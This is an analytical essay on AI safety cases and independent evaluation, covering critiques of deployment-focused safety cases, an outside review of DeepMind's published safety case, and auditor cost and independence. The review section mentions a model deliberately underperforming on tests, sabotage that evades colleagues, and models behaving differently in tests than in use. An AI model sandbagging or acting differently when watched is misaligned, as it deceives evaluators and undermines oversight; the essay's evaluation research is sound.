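Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believe. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York fear that AI researchers are heading towards it. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system goes out of use, so that it can change what they build. But a widely cited AI framework by Clymer and others concentrates on the decision to deploy a finished model. The critics also object to a template that uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without the argument needed to connect the two.

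The AI researchers have considered these points. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decisions about training, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have discussed development steps, though too briefly to satisfy the critics. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, has a different worry, that writing safety cases is bad for people's reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

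The engineers seem right that a safety case written at the end of development comes too late to improve the design, but their approach may work less well for AI than they suggest. An aircraft engineer can calculate how thickening a panel affects its strength, while an AI developer often has to test the finished model to find out what a change in training did. A record of careful development is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such records were strong enough evidence even for aircraft software. Still, some choices can only be made early. For example, leaving material about weapons out of the training data might reduce a danger that no later test could reliably rule out.

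### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Barrett and colleagues wanted to know what outsiders could add to a safety case. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the one DeepMind had published. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that they are right. Each read the case alone before they compared notes. They then listed ways the model could cause severe harm and searched for counterexamples to the argument.

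Many of the gaps concerned what the case covered. DeepMind had not specified whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory that people might attach to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

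The reviewers disputed the premise that severe harm takes exceptional stealth. They cited the CrowdStrike update, which cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more although nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a faulty program that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own threshold. Both examples were also accidents, whereas a saboteur has to get a harmful change past colleagues who may be suspicious. The examples therefore show that ordinary controls can miss a disastrous change, but not how much stealth a saboteur would need.

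The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and a model that deliberately did badly would have produced the same results.

This is a demanding standard for a document that may have been meant only as research. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide anything, but they judged it as if a deployment depended on it. They also called it unusually explicit and praised DeepMind for publishing it. They could challenge the premise about stealth only because DeepMind had written it down, whereas a table of test scores would have relied on a similar premise without stating it.

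### Remedies and the conditions they repair

The easiest remedy is to state a claim with its bounds. An assessor could replace "safe against misuse" with, for example, "We sent this version 2,100 separate requests on the subjects listed. Our grader found no harmful answers, which suggests a rate below about 0.14% for requests of this kind. We did not test long conversations." This wording lowers the stated protection to what the evidence supports, even when the test is weak, but it doesn't improve the search or the measure. It also works only if the bounds reach the people who rely on the certificate, and the limits stated in EN 397 often don't.

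Letting certificates expire addresses the model condition, which requires the assessed system to be the one in use. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops holding. Barrett and colleagues similarly want a safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. Deciding which changes matter is difficult. If every update cancelled the certificate and a new evaluation took 20 working days, a developer who released monthly updates without waiting for the evaluation would have a valid certificate for about one working day a month. Assessors could re-test fully after a new training run or a serious incident and use quick automated checks for everything else, but those checks might miss a small change that matters.

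Paying people to refute a certificate improves the search for errors. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the attack that ended HAWK's candidacy, far less than it would cost to replace a broken standard. Searchers also need protection from lawsuits, and Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for good-faith research. If nobody claims the reward, the sponsor can judge how strongly that supports the certificate only by also testing whether the searchers can find a known dangerous ability in another model.

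An outsider who sees a model only in tests cannot know whether it behaves the same way elsewhere, and only access can do much about this problem of constancy. An assessor with records of ordinary use could compare the model's behavior there with its behavior in tests, as OpenAI's researchers did with their own models. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. California's panel wants licensed verifiers to have sufficient access to models and to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

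Incident reports help with the use condition because they reveal circumstances that no evaluator thought to test. But they arrive after the harm, and they improve certification only if someone works out which test should have caught the fault and then changes that test.

None of these remedies makes the measure itself more valid. If a refusal rate does not track harm, assessors can measure it independently, repeatedly and with full access and still learn little about harm. They would need research into which test results predict what happens in use. That research depends on incident reports, and so far developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish them.

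### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Developers are often reluctant to give assessors enough time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model but got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators states that at least 20 working days are often necessary. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review.

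Delay leaves people without a useful model, and rivals may not wait. But four person-months is a trivial expense for a company with $500 million in revenue, and assessors could start before the model is finished. Smaller firms would find it harder, which may be why Hassabis would exempt start-ups. BSA, which represents software companies, opposed SB 813 as premature and argued that it did too little to ensure that state-designated auditors were competent. The second complaint is serious, because a rapidly growing market for auditors will attract some incompetent ones.

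Secrecy is sometimes justified. For example, a full report on how to get weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises and publishing a summary. Under SB 813, designated auditors may redact their annual reports to the state, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Five years seems short, given that Sheppard and colleagues found the missing measurements in the chlorpyrifos study almost fifty years after the experiment.

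Evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to solve. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result, but the auditor may still want to be hired again. METR, a well-known evaluation group, doesn't take payment from AI companies. But according to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that its access to unreleased models, and to computing it doesn't fully pay for, gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of Anthropic's products.

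Letting developers choose their assessor makes this worse. Suppose a system has a serious fault, and each of five auditors independently has a 30% chance of missing it. A developer who hires one auditor at random has a 30% chance of an undeserved pass, while a developer who can quietly try all five and publish the best result has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵). Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

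California's panel suggests that state officials could assign the auditors. This would stop companies from shopping for auditors, but the auditors would depend on the officials. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that members of the Trump administration had distrusted leading evaluators for their supposed ideology, and that David Sacks, its former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An auditor who needed such officials' approval might hesitate to publish an unwelcome result. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a board independent of both them and the government could assign the audits. The body Hassabis proposes might come close to this, if its board is as independent as he intends.
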